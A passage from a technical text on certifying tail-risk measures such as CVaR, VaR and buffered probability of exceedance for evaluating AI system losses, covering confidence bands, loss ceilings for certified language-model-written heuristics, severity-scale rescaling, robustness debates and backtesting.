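The DKW band is looser than necessary for tail averages because it is as wide in the tail as in the middle of the distribution. After 14,979 runs, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that at most 0.02% of uses have a loss above the largest one observed. The DKW bound is calculated as if 1% of uses, fifty times as many, had a loss at the ceiling.

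*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) uses bands that narrow towards the top. For a continuous loss, the value of F at the i-th smallest of n test losses follows a known distribution regardless of the system, and this value varies much less near the top than in the middle. The Berk–Jones band therefore sets a separate margin for each rank. Snell and colleagues drop the lower ranks, which don't affect a tail average, so that they can use the whole allowance δ on the upper ranks. They call the result a truncated Berk–Jones bound.

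They tested it on a program that lists the objects in a photograph. The program reports every object whose score is above a cut-off. The loss runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many objects the program misses and how many it wrongly reports. In each of 1,000 random splits of the data, they used 500 images to choose among 500 cut-offs and certify the chosen one, and another 1,500 to measure its actual loss. With p = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the averages were as follows.

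| Band | Certified CVaR | CVaR on the other images |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform width | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The uniform band does so badly because the certificate must hold for all 500 cut-offs, which leaves each one a δ of 0.0001. By the DKW formula, ε is then about 0.096, so nearly the whole 10% tail is assigned the maximum value of 1. Even the best bound is twice the measured value. No CVaR bound in this experiment was too low in any of the 1,000 splits, although a 95% guarantee permits 50 failures. Snell and colleagues attribute part of this conservatism to the correction for many cut-offs, which does not account for the similarity between neighbouring cut-offs.

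A band also bounds the mean, every quantile and every tail average simultaneously, so a customer or auditor can change the quantity after the test without new data. However, its bound on any one quantity can be looser than the bound from a method designed for that quantity. For the mean alone, Snell and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.055 with a method designed for means and 0.088 with the Berk–Jones band. For the 90th percentile alone, a single order statistic gave 0.166 and the band gave 0.179.

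Methods for bounding means also work for a tail average, because t + E[(L−t)₊]/p is an upper bound on CVaR for any t that the tester fixes in advance. In the running example, applying Hoeffding's inequality to (L−t)₊ at t = 10 gives 40 and 220 again. In general, the DKW bound equals the lowest Hoeffding bound over all t, so DKW's only advantage is that the tester need not choose t beforehand. An inequality that uses the sample variance gives a much tighter bound, since (L−10)₊ is zero in 98% of uses. The empirical Bernstein inequality, a standard example, gives 26 at M = 100 and 36 at M = 1,000 for the same 14,979 runs.

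Little further improvement is possible. A version of the system with an extra loss of 1,000 in just under 0.02% of uses would have a CVaR of about 26, and the tester would see no such loss in slightly more than 5% of campaigns, so a method that always reported less than 26 at M = 1,000 could not have 95% confidence. The tester still has to justify M, but with a good inequality, a cautious choice loosens the bound far less than the DKW figures suggest.

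### Assumptions about the tail in place of a ceiling

Some losses have no natural ceiling, such as the cost of an accident. The tester can then assume that very large losses are rare enough. One way is to assume a known limit K on an average of powers of the loss, E[L¹⁺ᵟ'] ≤ K, where δ' is positive and has nothing to do with the confidence level. For a non-negative loss and δ' = 1, the quantity is the mean square of the loss, and the worst share ε of uses can contribute at most √(εK) to the expected loss. This replaces εM in the DKW bound:

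CVaR₁₋ₚ ≤ [(p−ε) × C + √(εK)] / p.

The mean square of the loss in the running example is 64. A tester who knew this would get a bound of (1.0 + 0.8)/0.05 = 36 at ε = 0.01, without assuming a ceiling on the loss. If the tester could guarantee only that the mean square is below 6,400, the bound would be 180. This limit is no easier to check than a ceiling, because a rare loss missing from the sample can also make the mean square arbitrarily large.

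Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study how fast sample estimates improve under such an assumption. With δ' = 1, the error shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. With δ' = 0.5, it shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much. They prove that no method can improve on these rates without stronger assumptions. However, their theorem for a single fixed system limits how far the sample CVaR can lie above the true value. A certificate has to limit how far it can lie below, so the theorem as stated doesn't provide one.

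A single observation can reverse which of two designs has the lower sample CVaR, even when one is clearly better in the population. When losses have heavy tails, a team that picks designs by sample CVaR can therefore expect some of its choices to depend on one unusual test case.

Stronger assumptions about the shape of the tail give better rates. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) derives a bound for unbounded losses with sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential tails, which fall at least as fast as those of some normal or exponential distribution. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) uses the ordinary sample CVaR for light tails. For heavy tails, it assumes a bounded moment and uses an estimator that cuts off very large observations so that a few of them cannot dominate the result.

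Mulumudi and colleagues note that these earlier results assume a strictly increasing distribution function. That excludes losses with gaps between their possible values, including any rating scale and the running example. A certificate also needs a number that bounds the tail, such as the scale of an exponential that the tail must stay below. If the tester estimates that number from the same data, the stated confidence depends on extrapolating the tail beyond the largest observation.

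### Certifying that one program improves on another

Karimi and colleagues computed DKW certificates for heuristics written by a language model. Heuristics are fast rules that give good but not always optimal answers, in this case for tasks such as assigning virtual machines to servers. The model writes a replacement H' for an existing heuristic H, and a system called TAILOR searches for these replacements and certifies them.

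For a workload I, let H(I) be the cost of the old program and H'(I) the cost of its replacement. TAILOR certifies an upper bound on the CVaR at level 0.95 of the paired difference Δ(I) = H'(I) − H(I), which is negative when the replacement is better. If the bound is negative, the replacement is better on average even over the 5% of workloads where it compares worst with the old program. It is then also better on average over all workloads, since the mean never exceeds CVaR.

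What an operator would really like to know is how far each program is from the best possible cost, OPT(I). Computing OPT is usually too slow. Subadditivity makes it unnecessary, because H' − OPT is the sum of H − OPT and Δ, so

CVaR(H' − OPT) ≤ CVaR(H − OPT) + CVaR(Δ).

Therefore, if the CVaR of Δ is negative, the average distance from the optimum over each program's worst 5% of workloads has fallen.

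Quantiles give no such proof. Suppose the old program is 10 above the optimum on 4% of workloads and 1 above it on the rest. The new program is 9 worse than the old one on a different 4% and 0.5 better everywhere else. The 95th percentile of Δ is −0.5, an apparent improvement, but the 95th percentile of the distance from the optimum rises from 1 to 9.5, because the new program is 9.5 or 10 above the optimum on 8% of workloads.

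The inequality is safe but can be very loose. Karimi and colleagues solved 28,000 small server-placement problems to optimality and compared five replacement programs with the old program. With the sample CVaR of Δ, the inequality gave lower bounds of 6 to 28 on the reduction in the tail distance from the optimum. The actual reductions were 1,685 to 2,157, from a starting value of 2,173. The worst differences and the worst distances mostly occurred on different problems, so adding the two tails greatly overstated the total.

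Before the search, TAILOR checks whether a certificate is possible. If the old program is already optimal on more than 5% of workloads, no replacement can beat it there, and CVaR of Δ cannot be negative. An easily computed lower bound on the optimal cost is often enough to detect this, because the old program must be optimal wherever its cost equals the bound. In one scheduling task the two were equal on 35.5% of workloads, so the researchers dropped the task. A counting bound of the Clopper–Pearson type accounts for the sampling error in this check.

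### Tail averages against percentiles as a target

The search itself needs a score, and Karimi and colleagues compared several. In their main case study, requests to a language-model service arrive one at a time, and the program accepts or rejects each without knowing how many will follow. The old program accepts requests in order of arrival until the batch is full. For each score, they ran five searches in which Claude Opus 5 wrote the programs, and measured the results on real request streams from later days. The table gives changes as a percentage of the old program's average cost, and a positive figure in the last column means the new program did worse.

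| Score that the search minimised | Average improvement | Streams made worse | Average Δ over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of Δ | 29.8% | 7.5% | +9.2% |
| 95th percentile of Δ | 12.3% | 0.2% | −4.1% |
| 99th percentile of Δ | 8.7% | under 0.01% | −4.6% |
| CVaR of Δ at 0.95 | 12.3% | under 0.01% | −6.0% |

Programs that minimised the mean rejected many low-value requests while waiting for better ones. This works on long streams, but it leaves the batch partly empty when a stream ends early. Programs that minimised CVaR limited how many requests they would reject. Adding deliberately hard workloads to the search did not fix the programs that minimised the mean.

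Across the three case studies, the improvement over the worst 5% was 46% to 62% larger with CVaR than with the 95th percentile of Δ. This comparison favours CVaR because it judges every program by CVaR, which only the CVaR searches minimised. It also rests on five searches per score, and the percentile searches varied widely. Their standard deviation was 2.3 points around a mean of −4.1%, compared with 0.3 points around −6.0% for the CVaR searches. In this task, protecting the tail greatly reduced the average improvement, as the first and last rows show. In the other two case studies, the CVaR programs also had the better average.

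### Where the ceilings came from

After each search, the researchers ran the chosen program and the old one on about 28,000 fresh workloads and computed the DKW bound at 99% confidence. They certified 24 of the 35 programs (five for each of seven tasks). The ceiling M is the most by which the chosen program can do worse than the old one. They derived it from each program's code and the limits on the workloads, not from the worst observed result.

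Some programs compute their own solution, compare it with the old program's and keep the better one. They can never do worse than the old program, so M = 0. In traffic routing, the scores computed by two such programs could still differ slightly from the official score because of rounding. The researchers counted at most 5.52 million arithmetic operations, bounded the accumulated rounding error, and set M to 0.000001. Two server-placement programs lack this safeguard, so the researchers calculated M from the worst possible solution. There are at most 70 sites, at least three of them are servers, and each remaining site is at most 2,000 from a server, so M = 67 × 2,000 = 134,000.

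Programs that must decide as requests arrive cannot go back and use the old program's answer. In the matching task, where the program accepts or rejects connections in a network, two programs could go wrong only in the first group of arrivals, so M = 4. The other three could lose a little in every group. For the language-model service, each decision depends on a limited set of facts, such as the remaining capacity and the number of rejections so far. The researchers could therefore use dynamic programming to find the largest possible loss over all request streams.

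| Task | M for the five programs | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Packing, all items known | 0 for all five | 5 |
| Traffic routing | 0 for three, 0.000001 for two | 4 |
| Server placement | 0 for three, 134,000 for two | 3 |
| Matching | 4 for two, 328 to 336 for three | 2 |
| Packing, items arriving one by one | 0 for two, 240 for three | 0 |
| Language-model requests | 600,000 to 2,250,000 | 5 |
| Azure virtual machines | not needed | 5 |

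The last task needed no ceiling because the researchers ran every workload in its finite set and computed CVaR exactly.

Karimi and colleagues do not report which programs passed, so any link between M and the verdicts is an inference. With 28,000 workloads, ε is about 0.009, which is 18% of the 5% tail. The bound can be negative only if the average improvement over the worst 4.1% of the sample is more than about 0.22M, or almost 30,000 when M = 134,000. The highest bound for server placement was 372% of the old program's average cost, which suggests an average cost of around 6,500, and no new program can save more than the old program's whole cost. The three certified server-placement programs were therefore almost certainly the three with M = 0. All five had a negative CVaR in the sample, so the other two probably failed because of their ceilings rather than their test results.

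The two certified matching programs were probably the two with M = 4, for the same reason. The explanation for online packing is less clear. Two of its programs reverted to the old one, so Δ is always 0 and they cannot be certified. To be certified, the other three would have needed to save more than 53 bins on average in their worst workloads, which a perfect packing always fits into 80 bins or fewer. But the sample CVaR was not negative on average in this task either, so a lower ceiling might not have helped.

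The ceilings for language-model requests are the largest in the table, but all five programs passed because only the ratio of M to the improvement matters. Costs there are in units of request value, and the improvements were also large in those units.

An engineer can often lower M by changing the system, for instance by adding a fallback to the old program, and this can improve the certificate more than further testing. The 99% confidence applies to each program separately, so across the 30 programs that needed sampling, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 30%. The certificates also cover only the quantity the researchers scored, on the workload distribution they tested. Many of the server-placement programs ran longer than their time allowance on new workloads, which no bound on Δ would show.

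### Estimating and certifying a buffered probability

The obvious estimate of bPOE replaces the expectation in the minimum formula with a sample mean. Mafusalov and colleagues prove that this estimate is too low on average. For any fixed a, the sample mean of the ramp (a(L−τ) + 1)₊ is correct on average, but the estimate uses the a with the lowest mean in the sample, and that mean tends to be low partly by chance. The bias shrinks as the sample grows.

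For an exponential loss with mean 1 and τ = 5, the true bPOE is 0.018. With 500 runs, their formulas give a bias of about −0.001 and a standard deviation of about 0.0085, so random error is the larger problem. A worse failure occurs when no loss in the sample exceeds the threshold, because the estimate is then exactly zero. This happens in about 3% of campaigns in the exponential case. In the running example at τ = 20, it takes 598 runs to keep the chance of a zero estimate below 5%, even though the true bPOE is as high as 0.06.

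Mafusalov and colleagues also show that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, which gives an approximate margin of error but not a certificate. When the estimate is zero, the estimated variance is also zero, so the tester would report a bPOE of zero with no uncertainty.

One suggestion for very rare failures is to assume a shape for the loss distribution. If the loss is normal, the tester can estimate its mean and standard deviation from a modest sample and calculate bPOE at thresholds far beyond any observed loss. Another suggestion is importance sampling, in which the tester shifts the draws towards high losses and reweights them. For the exponential loss at τ = 5, the best shift cuts the variance by a factor of about 108. Both methods need a good model of the distribution in the region where there are no data.

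Inverting a CVaR bound gives a valid certificate for bPOE. Let U(p) be the DKW upper bound on CVaR at level 1−p. If the DKW band holds, CVaR₁₋ₚ ≤ U(p) for every p at once. The tester reports the smallest p with U(p) ≤ τ. At that p, CVaR₁₋ₚ is at most τ, so bPOE(τ) is at most p, with the same confidence 1−δ as the band. If no p below 1 satisfies U(p) ≤ τ, the tester reports 1.

The bound has to hold at all levels because the tester chooses p after seeing the data. A CVaR bound valid only at one level chosen beforehand can still show that a system meets a fixed limit on bPOE. The bands of Snell and colleagues cover all levels and can replace DKW in the procedure. The truncated version covers only the levels the tester designed it for.

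In the running example with ε = 0.01 and M = 100, the tester adds 0.01 to the probability of a loss of 100. The worst 13% of uses then contribute 0.015 × 100 + 0.015 × 20 + 0.08 × 10 = 2.6, so their average loss is 2.6/0.13 = 20. The certificate at τ = 20 is therefore 0.13, about twice the true value of 0.06. It rises to 0.58 at M = 1,000, and it is 1 for any M of 1,840 or more, because the tester can no longer rule out a mean loss of 20. For any M, counting failures in the same 14,979 runs would certify POE at about 0.006, compared with a true value of 0.005.

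The tester can also fix a in advance and bound the mean of the ramp, because for any a ≥ 0 that mean is an upper bound on bPOE at thresholds below the largest possible loss. With a = 0.1 and the empirical Bernstein inequality, the certificate is 0.08 at M = 100 and 0.13 at M = 1,000.

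## How much does each quantity depend on how severity is scored?

Every loss in a certificate is a number that somebody assigned to an outcome. If the losses are costs in dollars, a loss of 100 is five times a loss of 20. But a reviewer who grades chatbot answers for harm from 0 to 10 may be sure that a 10 is worse than a 6 and a 6 worse than a 4, yet have no idea whether the step from 6 to 10 is twice the step from 4 to 6. Such scores only rank outcomes, so any other numbers in the same order would describe them equally well. Changing the scores while keeping their order never changes a comparison based on POE or VaR, but it can reverse one based on CVaR or bPOE, because these average the scores.

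### Stretching the scale

Let φ be any strictly increasing, continuous function, and replace every loss L by φ(L). A loss exceeds τ exactly when the new score exceeds φ(τ), so POE stays the same if the tester rescales the threshold too. Dahl and Huseby (2020), in *Environmental contours and optimal design*, prove the matching rule for VaR:

VaR₁₋ₚ(φ(L)) = φ(VaR₁₋ₚ(L)).

If one system has a lower VaR than another, it still does after rescaling, and a certified bound U becomes a certified bound φ(U).

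Only quantiles have this rescaling property. Chambers (2006) proved this in *A Simple Axiomatization of Quantiles on the Domain of Distribution Functions* using two further conditions, monotonicity and a form of continuity. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022) showed in *One axiom to rule them all* that the rescaling property alone is enough. So a tester whose scores only rank outcomes has to use a quantile to get a summary on the same scale that follows every rescaling.

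The drawback is that VaR ignores how bad the tail is. *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021) uses the term locality for the property that moving probability above a quantile, without moving any across it, does not change the quantile. The earlier table of three systems with worst losses of 100, 1,000 and 3,780 can also describe one system graded by three reviewers who agree on the order of the outcomes and on every score but the highest. All three get a VaR of 10, but their CVaRs are 22, 112 and 390.

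CVaR and bPOE keep their meaning only under a change of unit and origin. CVaR follows such a change because it is positively homogeneous and translation-equivariant. For a > 0, the bPOE of aL + b at aτ + b equals the bPOE of L at τ, because the factor a merges with the slope that the minimum formula already optimises. Bending the scale is different. If φ is convex, so that steps get larger towards the top, Dahl and Huseby use Jensen's inequality to show that

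φ(CVaR₁₋ₚ(L)) ≤ CVaR₁₋ₚ(φ(L)).

For a concave φ, the inequality is reversed. The table shows VaR and CVaR for the running example under a concave and a convex rescaling, converted back to the original units.

| Scale used for averaging | POE at 20 | VaR at 0.95 | CVaR at 0.95 | bPOE at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the loss | 0.005 | 10 | 18.0 | 0.041 |
| Original loss | 0.005 | 10 | 22 | 0.06 |
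| Square of the loss | 0.005 | 10 | 34.4 | 0.16 |

Under a CVaR requirement with p = 0.05 and τ = 20, this system passes on the square-root scale and fails on the other two.

### Two systems that change places

Suppose system A scores 6 with probability 0.06 and otherwise 0. System B scores 4 with probability 0.05, 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. At p = 0.05, every outcome in A's tail scores 6, so its CVaR is 6. B's tail consists of the 1% at 10 and four of the five percentage points at 4, so its CVaR is (0.01 × 10 + 0.04 × 4)/0.05 = 5.2.

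Replacing each score s with 2ˢ − 1 changes the scores 4, 6 and 10 to 15, 63 and 1,023. This scale would be reasonable if each extra grade meant roughly twice the harm.

| Quantity at p = 0.05 | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| VaR, original scores | 6 | 4 |
| CVaR, original scores | 6 | 5.2 |
| VaR, rescaled | 63 | 15 |
| CVaR, rescaled | 63 | 216.6 |

B has a lower CVaR than A on the original scale but a much higher one after rescaling. The ordering by bPOE also reverses. At a threshold of 5, bPOE is 0.072 for A and 0.06 for B, and at the rescaled threshold of 31, it is 0.12 for A and 0.35 for B.

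Of every five uses in the tail, choosing B over A makes one worse, from 6 to 10, and four better, from 6 to 4. B therefore has the lower CVaR exactly when

φ(10) − φ(6) < 4 × (φ(6) − φ(4)).

To use CVaR, reviewers must be able to say whether the step from 6 to 10 is more than four times as bad as the step from 4 to 6. If they can't, they are accepting the answer implied by the original scores.

B has the lower VaR on both scales, but that is weak evidence that B is safer. At p = 0.005, VaR is 6 for A and 10 for B, so A ranks better on every scale. With VaR, the tester doesn't have to decide how far apart the scores should be, but which system ranks better still depends on p.

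Some CVaR comparisons hold under every increasing rescaling of severity. Dahl and Huseby show that the CVaR of φ(L) is the average of φ(VaR₁₋ᵤ) over u from 0 to p. So if one system's quantile is no higher than the other's at every u in that range, its CVaR is no higher on any increasing scale. The quantiles of A and B cross at u = 0.01, which is why the order of their CVaRs depends on φ.

When reviewers cannot agree on the spacing but can agree on the steepest plausible scale, the tester can certify CVaR on that scale. Jensen's inequality then gives a valid bound on any other scale that is a concave function of it. The converted bound is looser, partly because the loss ceiling is higher on the steep scale. With 14,979 runs, a sample that matches the population and a top score of 10, the DKW bound for B is 6.4 on the original scale. On the steep scale, the ceiling is 1,023 and the bound is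 418, which converts back to 8.7 on the original scale.

### Pass/fail losses

Many tests record only whether a run failed. Let L be 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Any two-valued score is a change of unit and origin away from any other, so the spacing problem disappears, but so does all information about severity. If q is at most p, the worst share p contains all the failures and some passes, and CVaR is q/p. If q is larger, the tail contains only failures. So

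CVaR₁₋ₚ = min(1, q/p),

and VaR is 1 if q > p and 0 otherwise. For a threshold x between q and 1, bPOE is q/x, because a share q/x of uses that contains all the failures has an average loss of x.

All of these are functions of the failure rate q, so a tail average of pass/fail results adds no information to the failure rate. It can also lose information, because at p = 0.05 a system that fails in 6% of uses and one that fails in 60% both have a CVaR of 1.

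Treating a pass/fail loss as a general CVaR problem also wastes data. After 299 runs without a failure, the counting rule gives q ≤ 0.01 with 95% confidence, so CVaR ≤ 0.2 at p = 0.05. The DKW bound on CVaR from the same runs is still 1, the maximum possible value.

Dahl and Huseby use a loss of this kind to choose a structure. The total cost is the price of the design, plus a fixed amount K if the structure fails, where K is larger than the price of any design considered. If q is the failure probability, the VaR of the total cost is the price alone when q is at most p, and the price plus K when q is higher. Minimising VaR therefore selects the cheapest design that meets the limit p, if one exists, and gives no credit for a lower q. The CVaR is the price plus K × min(1, q/p), so reducing q further below p still lowers the second term. Even with CVaR, a cracked beam and a collapsed bridge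 add the same K if both count as failure.

### Capped losses

A tester who cannot prove a ceiling on the loss L can impose one by recording the smaller of L and a cap c. A rubric whose top grade means "catastrophic" does this implicitly, as does any score with a fixed range, such as a toxicity score from 0 to 1. The cap provides the known ceiling that CVaR certificates require, but the certificates then cover only the recorded loss.

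With a cap of 100, the three systems with worst losses of 100, 1,000 and 3,780 all have a CVaR of 22. As long as c is at least VaR, the true tail average is

CVaR₁₋ₚ(L) = CVaR₁₋ₚ(min(L, c)) + E[(L−c)₊]/p.

The last term is 0, 90 and 368 for the three systems, and capped data give no information about it. A capped certificate still limits how often losses reach the cap. With a certified bound of 22, the probability of a loss of 100 or more is at most 0.05 × 22/100 = 0.011, and the true probability is 0.005.

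A cap on the loss is acceptable if the loss has a real maximum, as when a refund can never exceed the purchase price. If the cap exists only because of the scoring form, as when the loss is a number of injuries and the form's highest box is "100 or more", the tester should report the result as a certificate for capped losses and state the cap.

### The dispute over extreme observations

Because CVaR depends on the size of the largest losses, one unusual test result can change its estimate a lot. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, argue that this is a serious defect. They use 1,000 loss scenarios that Société Générale supplied for a derivatives portfolio. At the 99% level, the sample VaR is $8.887 million and the sample CVaR is $9.291 million, less than 5% apart.

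They then add one scenario and recompute both. VaR only moves from the eleventh-largest original loss to the tenth-largest, however large the new loss is. CVaR averages about ten scenarios, so every extra $1 million in the new loss adds about $100,000 to it. A new loss of $20 million raises the sample CVaR by about 12%, and one of $200 million would roughly triple it.

Their general result uses a definition from robust statistics, in which an estimator is robust if a small change in the loss distribution causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimates, uniformly over all large sample sizes. Under the distance they use, moving probability ε to any other losses, however extreme, changes the loss distribution by at most ε. The sample VaR is robust wherever the true quantile is unique, but the sample CVaR is never robust unless the allowed changes to the loss distribution are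 restricted.

The same conflict affects every coherent measure built as a weighted average of quantiles. Subadditivity requires that a worse quantile never get less weight than a milder one, but robustness requires zero weight on the most extreme quantiles, so no weighting can satisfy both.

Cont and colleagues propose averaging VaR over the tail but leaving out the most extreme share, which is robust but not coherent. In the running example, the average over the worst 5% excluding the worst 0.5% is 13.3, whether the worst loss is 100 or 3,780. They also point out that if the omitted share is smaller than 1/n, the sample estimate is indistinguishable from the sample CVaR. Their definition of robustness describes behaviour as n grows, so at a given sample size the "robust" and the "non-robust" estimator can react to an outlier in practically the same way.

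VaR has weaknesses here too. At level 0.98 in the running example, every value from 10 to 20 is a quantile, and about half of large test campaigns would give 10 and the rest 20. The effect of added losses on VaR can also be large even though it is bounded. For a Pareto loss with a = 2 and p = 0.01, VaR is 10. Adding a small proportion of losses of any one size from just above 10 to about 15 moves VaR more than it moves CVaR, while larger added losses move CVaR more. VaR's robustness also depends on how it is estimated. Cont and colleagues find that if the tester fits a normal distribution and calculates VaR from it, the effect of an added loss grows with the square of its size.

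Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012) give the main reply in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*. Any distribution can be approximated arbitrarily closely, under the distance in question, by one with bounded losses. So an estimator required to give similar answers for both has to ignore the tail, which a measure of tail risk is meant to describe. The three authors also note that even the mean fails this test.

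Their alternative also compares the averages of some function of the loss, such as its absolute value, when judging whether two distributions are close. This leads to an index of robustness. Among convex risk measures that depend only on the loss distribution, the highest possible index is 1, which CVaR and the mean both reach. A measure that adds the root mean square of the losses worse than average has an index of 1/2. On this view, replacing VaR with CVaR loses some robustness, and replacing it with other tail-sensitive measures loses more.

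### Which argument applies to a certificate?

Cont and colleagues define robustness relative to a set of plausible distributions, and they call the case where every distribution is plausible too restrictive for most uses. A CVaR certificate with a proven ceiling M on losses narrows that set. If losses lie between 0 and M, changing a share ε of outcomes moves CVaR by at most εM/p, so CVaR is robust by their definition. The formal objection that CVaR is not robust then no longer holds, but a single loss can still change the estimate substantially if M is large. In 1,000 runs at p = 0.05, one added loss can raise the sample CVaR by about 2 when M = 100 and about 20 when M = 1,000.

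Certificates also react differently from estimates. In the running example, with 14,979 runs and M = 1,000, adding one run with a loss of 1,000 raises the DKW bound on CVaR from 220 to about 221 and the empirical Bernstein bound from 36 to about 39. The increases are small because both bounds already allowed for losses of that size outside the sample. Doubling the ceiling M raises the DKW bound by 200. An auditor should therefore spend more time on the argument for the ceiling than on occasional extreme results.

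In a short campaign, the VaR certificate is sensitive to a single severe loss. With 299 runs, one loss of 1,000 raises the bound on the 99th percentile to 1,000, while the POE bound rises only from 0.010 to 0.0158, regardless of the failure's severity.

Much of the case for robustness depends on the assumption that an extreme observation may be an error. Mulumudi and colleagues propose a CVaR estimator for data in which a share of the records is corrupted. It truncates very large losses, splits the data into blocks and takes the median of the block results. These steps make sense for a faulty price feed, but in a safety test they would suppress a genuine rare disaster, because the numbers alone don't distinguish it from a typing mistake.

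A tester can usually do better by checking the record to see what happened. The rule for checking must be fixed in advance and cover low scores too. A team that rechecks only its worst results will mostly lower the recorded losses, and its stated confidence will no longer hold.

Scoring harm too low is more dangerous to users than scoring it too high. Suppose the worst loss is 1,000 and reviewers miss half of these cases and record them as 0. The CVaR of the recorded losses at level 0.95 is then 62.5 instead of 112, POE at 20 is 0.0025 instead of 0.005, and VaR is still 10. If a separate check shows that reviewers miss serious harm in at most a share ε of all uses, the tester can add ε to a POE bound or εM/p to a CVaR bound. With ε = 0.001, M = 1,000 and p = 0.05, the CVaR correction is 20. The evidence for a CVaR bound must therefore include accurate scoring of the rare severe cases. Being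 unable to provide this is a stronger reason to prefer POE than the possibility of an outlier.

The argument changes again when a developer optimises against the measure. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (Embrechts, Schied and Wang, 2018) finds that in many simple problems, minimising VaR generally leads to solutions that are not robust, while minimising CVaR generally leads to robust ones. Suppose a developer has reduced VaR at level 0.95 to 0 by confining all losses, each of 100, to exactly 5% of uses. If the true share is 5.1%, VaR is 100. CVaR is 100 in both cases, so minimising it would have given the developer no reason to choose that design.

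## Can a certificate be checked against what happens in use?

Under a certificate for POE or VaR, losses should exceed the threshold in at most a share p of uses. Once the system is in use, a monitor can check this by scoring a random sample of uses and comparing the share of exceedances with p. A certificate for CVaR also limits the size of the worst losses, so counting exceedances is not enough to check it.

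### Counting exceedances

Suppose a tester has certified with 95% confidence that POE at τ is at most 0.01, and a monitor then scores 1,000 independent uses. If POE is exactly 0.01, the number of failures is binomial with mean 10, and the chance of 16 or more is 4.8%. That chance is smaller if POE is lower, so a monitor who raises the alarm at 16 or more failures has a false-alarm rate below 5%. The test detects a true POE of 0.02 about 85% of the time, but a true POE of 0.015 only about 43%.

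An alarm doesn't show what went wrong. The certificate may be one of the 5% that are false, users may bring harder cases than the tester drew, or the monitor may score more strictly than the tester did. If test and use match, an alarm requires a false certificate or an unlucky count, so the chance of an alarm is at most 9.8%. The calculation also assumes that uses are independent. If every failure occurs twice, for instance because each attacker tries twice, a system with a POE of 0.01 reaches 16 failures about 13% of the time.

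Banks forecast VaR every day and later compare the forecasts with the actual losses, which is called backtesting. Market losses are not independent, because turbulent days come in runs. But Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, point out that the number of exceedances is binomial under almost no assumptions. If each forecast is the correct quantile given everything known the day before, the chance of an exceedance tomorrow is p whatever happened earlier, so the exceedances are independent. This argument works for forecasts one day ahead. It does not apply to a fixed certificate, because nobody updates the certificate when conditions change.

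A bank with bad forecasts can still have exceedances on exactly 1% of days, if it forecasts an impossibly large loss on 99 days out of every 100 and an impossibly small one on the other day. Nolde and Ziegel therefore test whether the exceedance rate is right given what the bank knew, for example by checking whether exceedances tend to follow one another or depend on the forecast.

They also note that passing such a test doesn't show that the forecasts are correct, and that a prudent regulator would presume them too low until the data disprove it. A certificate uses the same logic, which requires more data. If the exceedance probability is 0.01, a year of 250 trading days has an 8% chance of having no exceedances, so even a year without any could not overturn the presumption at the 5% level.

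### A scoring rule for VaR, and none for CVaR

A scoring rule compares two forecasters by giving each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The forecaster with the lower average penalty is judged better. This is fair only if the true value gets the lowest penalty on average. A quantity is elicitable if some scoring rule gives its true value a lower average penalty than any other report. The mean is elicitable, for instance, because it alone minimises the average squared error.

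For VaR at level 1−p, the standard penalty for reporting r when the loss turns out to be L is

p(r − L) if L ≤ r, and (1−p)(L − r) if L > r.

With p = 0.05, each unit by which the loss exceeds the report adds 19 times as much to the penalty as each unit by which it falls short. Raising r slightly adds p per unit to the penalty when L ≤ r and subtracts 1−p per unit when L > r. The two effects balance when P(L ≤ r) = 1−p, which defines the quantile for a continuous loss. In the running example, where VaR is 10, a report of 10 has an average penalty of 1.02, compared with 1.52 for a report of 0 and 1.32 for a report of 20.

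CVaR has no such rule, as Gneiting proved in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009). His proof uses a mixture, much like the earlier example of pooling two user groups. Take p = 0.05 and two systems:

- System A has a loss of 0 in 95% of uses, 10 in 2.5% and 30 in 2.5%.
- System B has a loss of 15 in 95% of uses and 20 in 5%.

A and B both have a CVaR of 20. If a scoring rule for CVaR existed, a report of 20 would have the lowest average penalty for both. Any report's average penalty for an equal mixture of A and B is halfway between its penalties for A and for B, so 20 would also be the best report for the mixture. But the worst 5% of the mixture consists of 1.25 percentage points at 30, 2.5 at 20 and 1.25 at 15, which average 21.25. No scoring rule can therefore make the true CVaR the best report for all three distributions. The same argument rules out a scoring rule for bPOE, since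 mixing two systems with equal bPOE can raise it. POE at a fixed threshold is elicitable because it is the mean of a pass/fail variable.

Gneiting thought this result challenged the use of CVaR as a predictive measure of risk, and might partly explain why so few researchers had evaluated CVaR forecasts. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) concludes that without elicitability, nobody can tell which forecast is best by comparing the forecasts' errors.

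### Scoring VaR and CVaR together

Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair under mild conditions. A forecaster reports v for VaR and c for CVaR. When c is positive, one valid penalty is

[v + (L−v)₊/p] / c + ln c.

By the minimum formula, the average of the bracket is lowest when v is the true VaR, where it equals the true CVaR. This leaves CVaR/c + ln c, which is lowest when c equals CVaR. The mixture argument no longer applies because systems A and B have different VaRs, 0 and 15, and therefore different pairs of VaR and CVaR.

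Davis, in *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014), says that the argument against CVaR "has now fallen by the wayside", which is true of the claim that CVaR forecasts cannot be scored at all. But the joint score also penalises errors in VaR, so it can rank a forecast with the right CVaR below one with the wrong CVaR. In the running example, the correct (VaR, CVaR) pair (10, 22) has an average penalty of 4.09, while (10, 15) has 4.17 and (0, 22) has 4.55.

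*What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) suggests backtesting and comparing forecasts in two steps, first the VaR forecasts and then the CVaR forecasts that build on them. It warns that this may not lead to the best choice of model.

### Does a test need a scoring rule?

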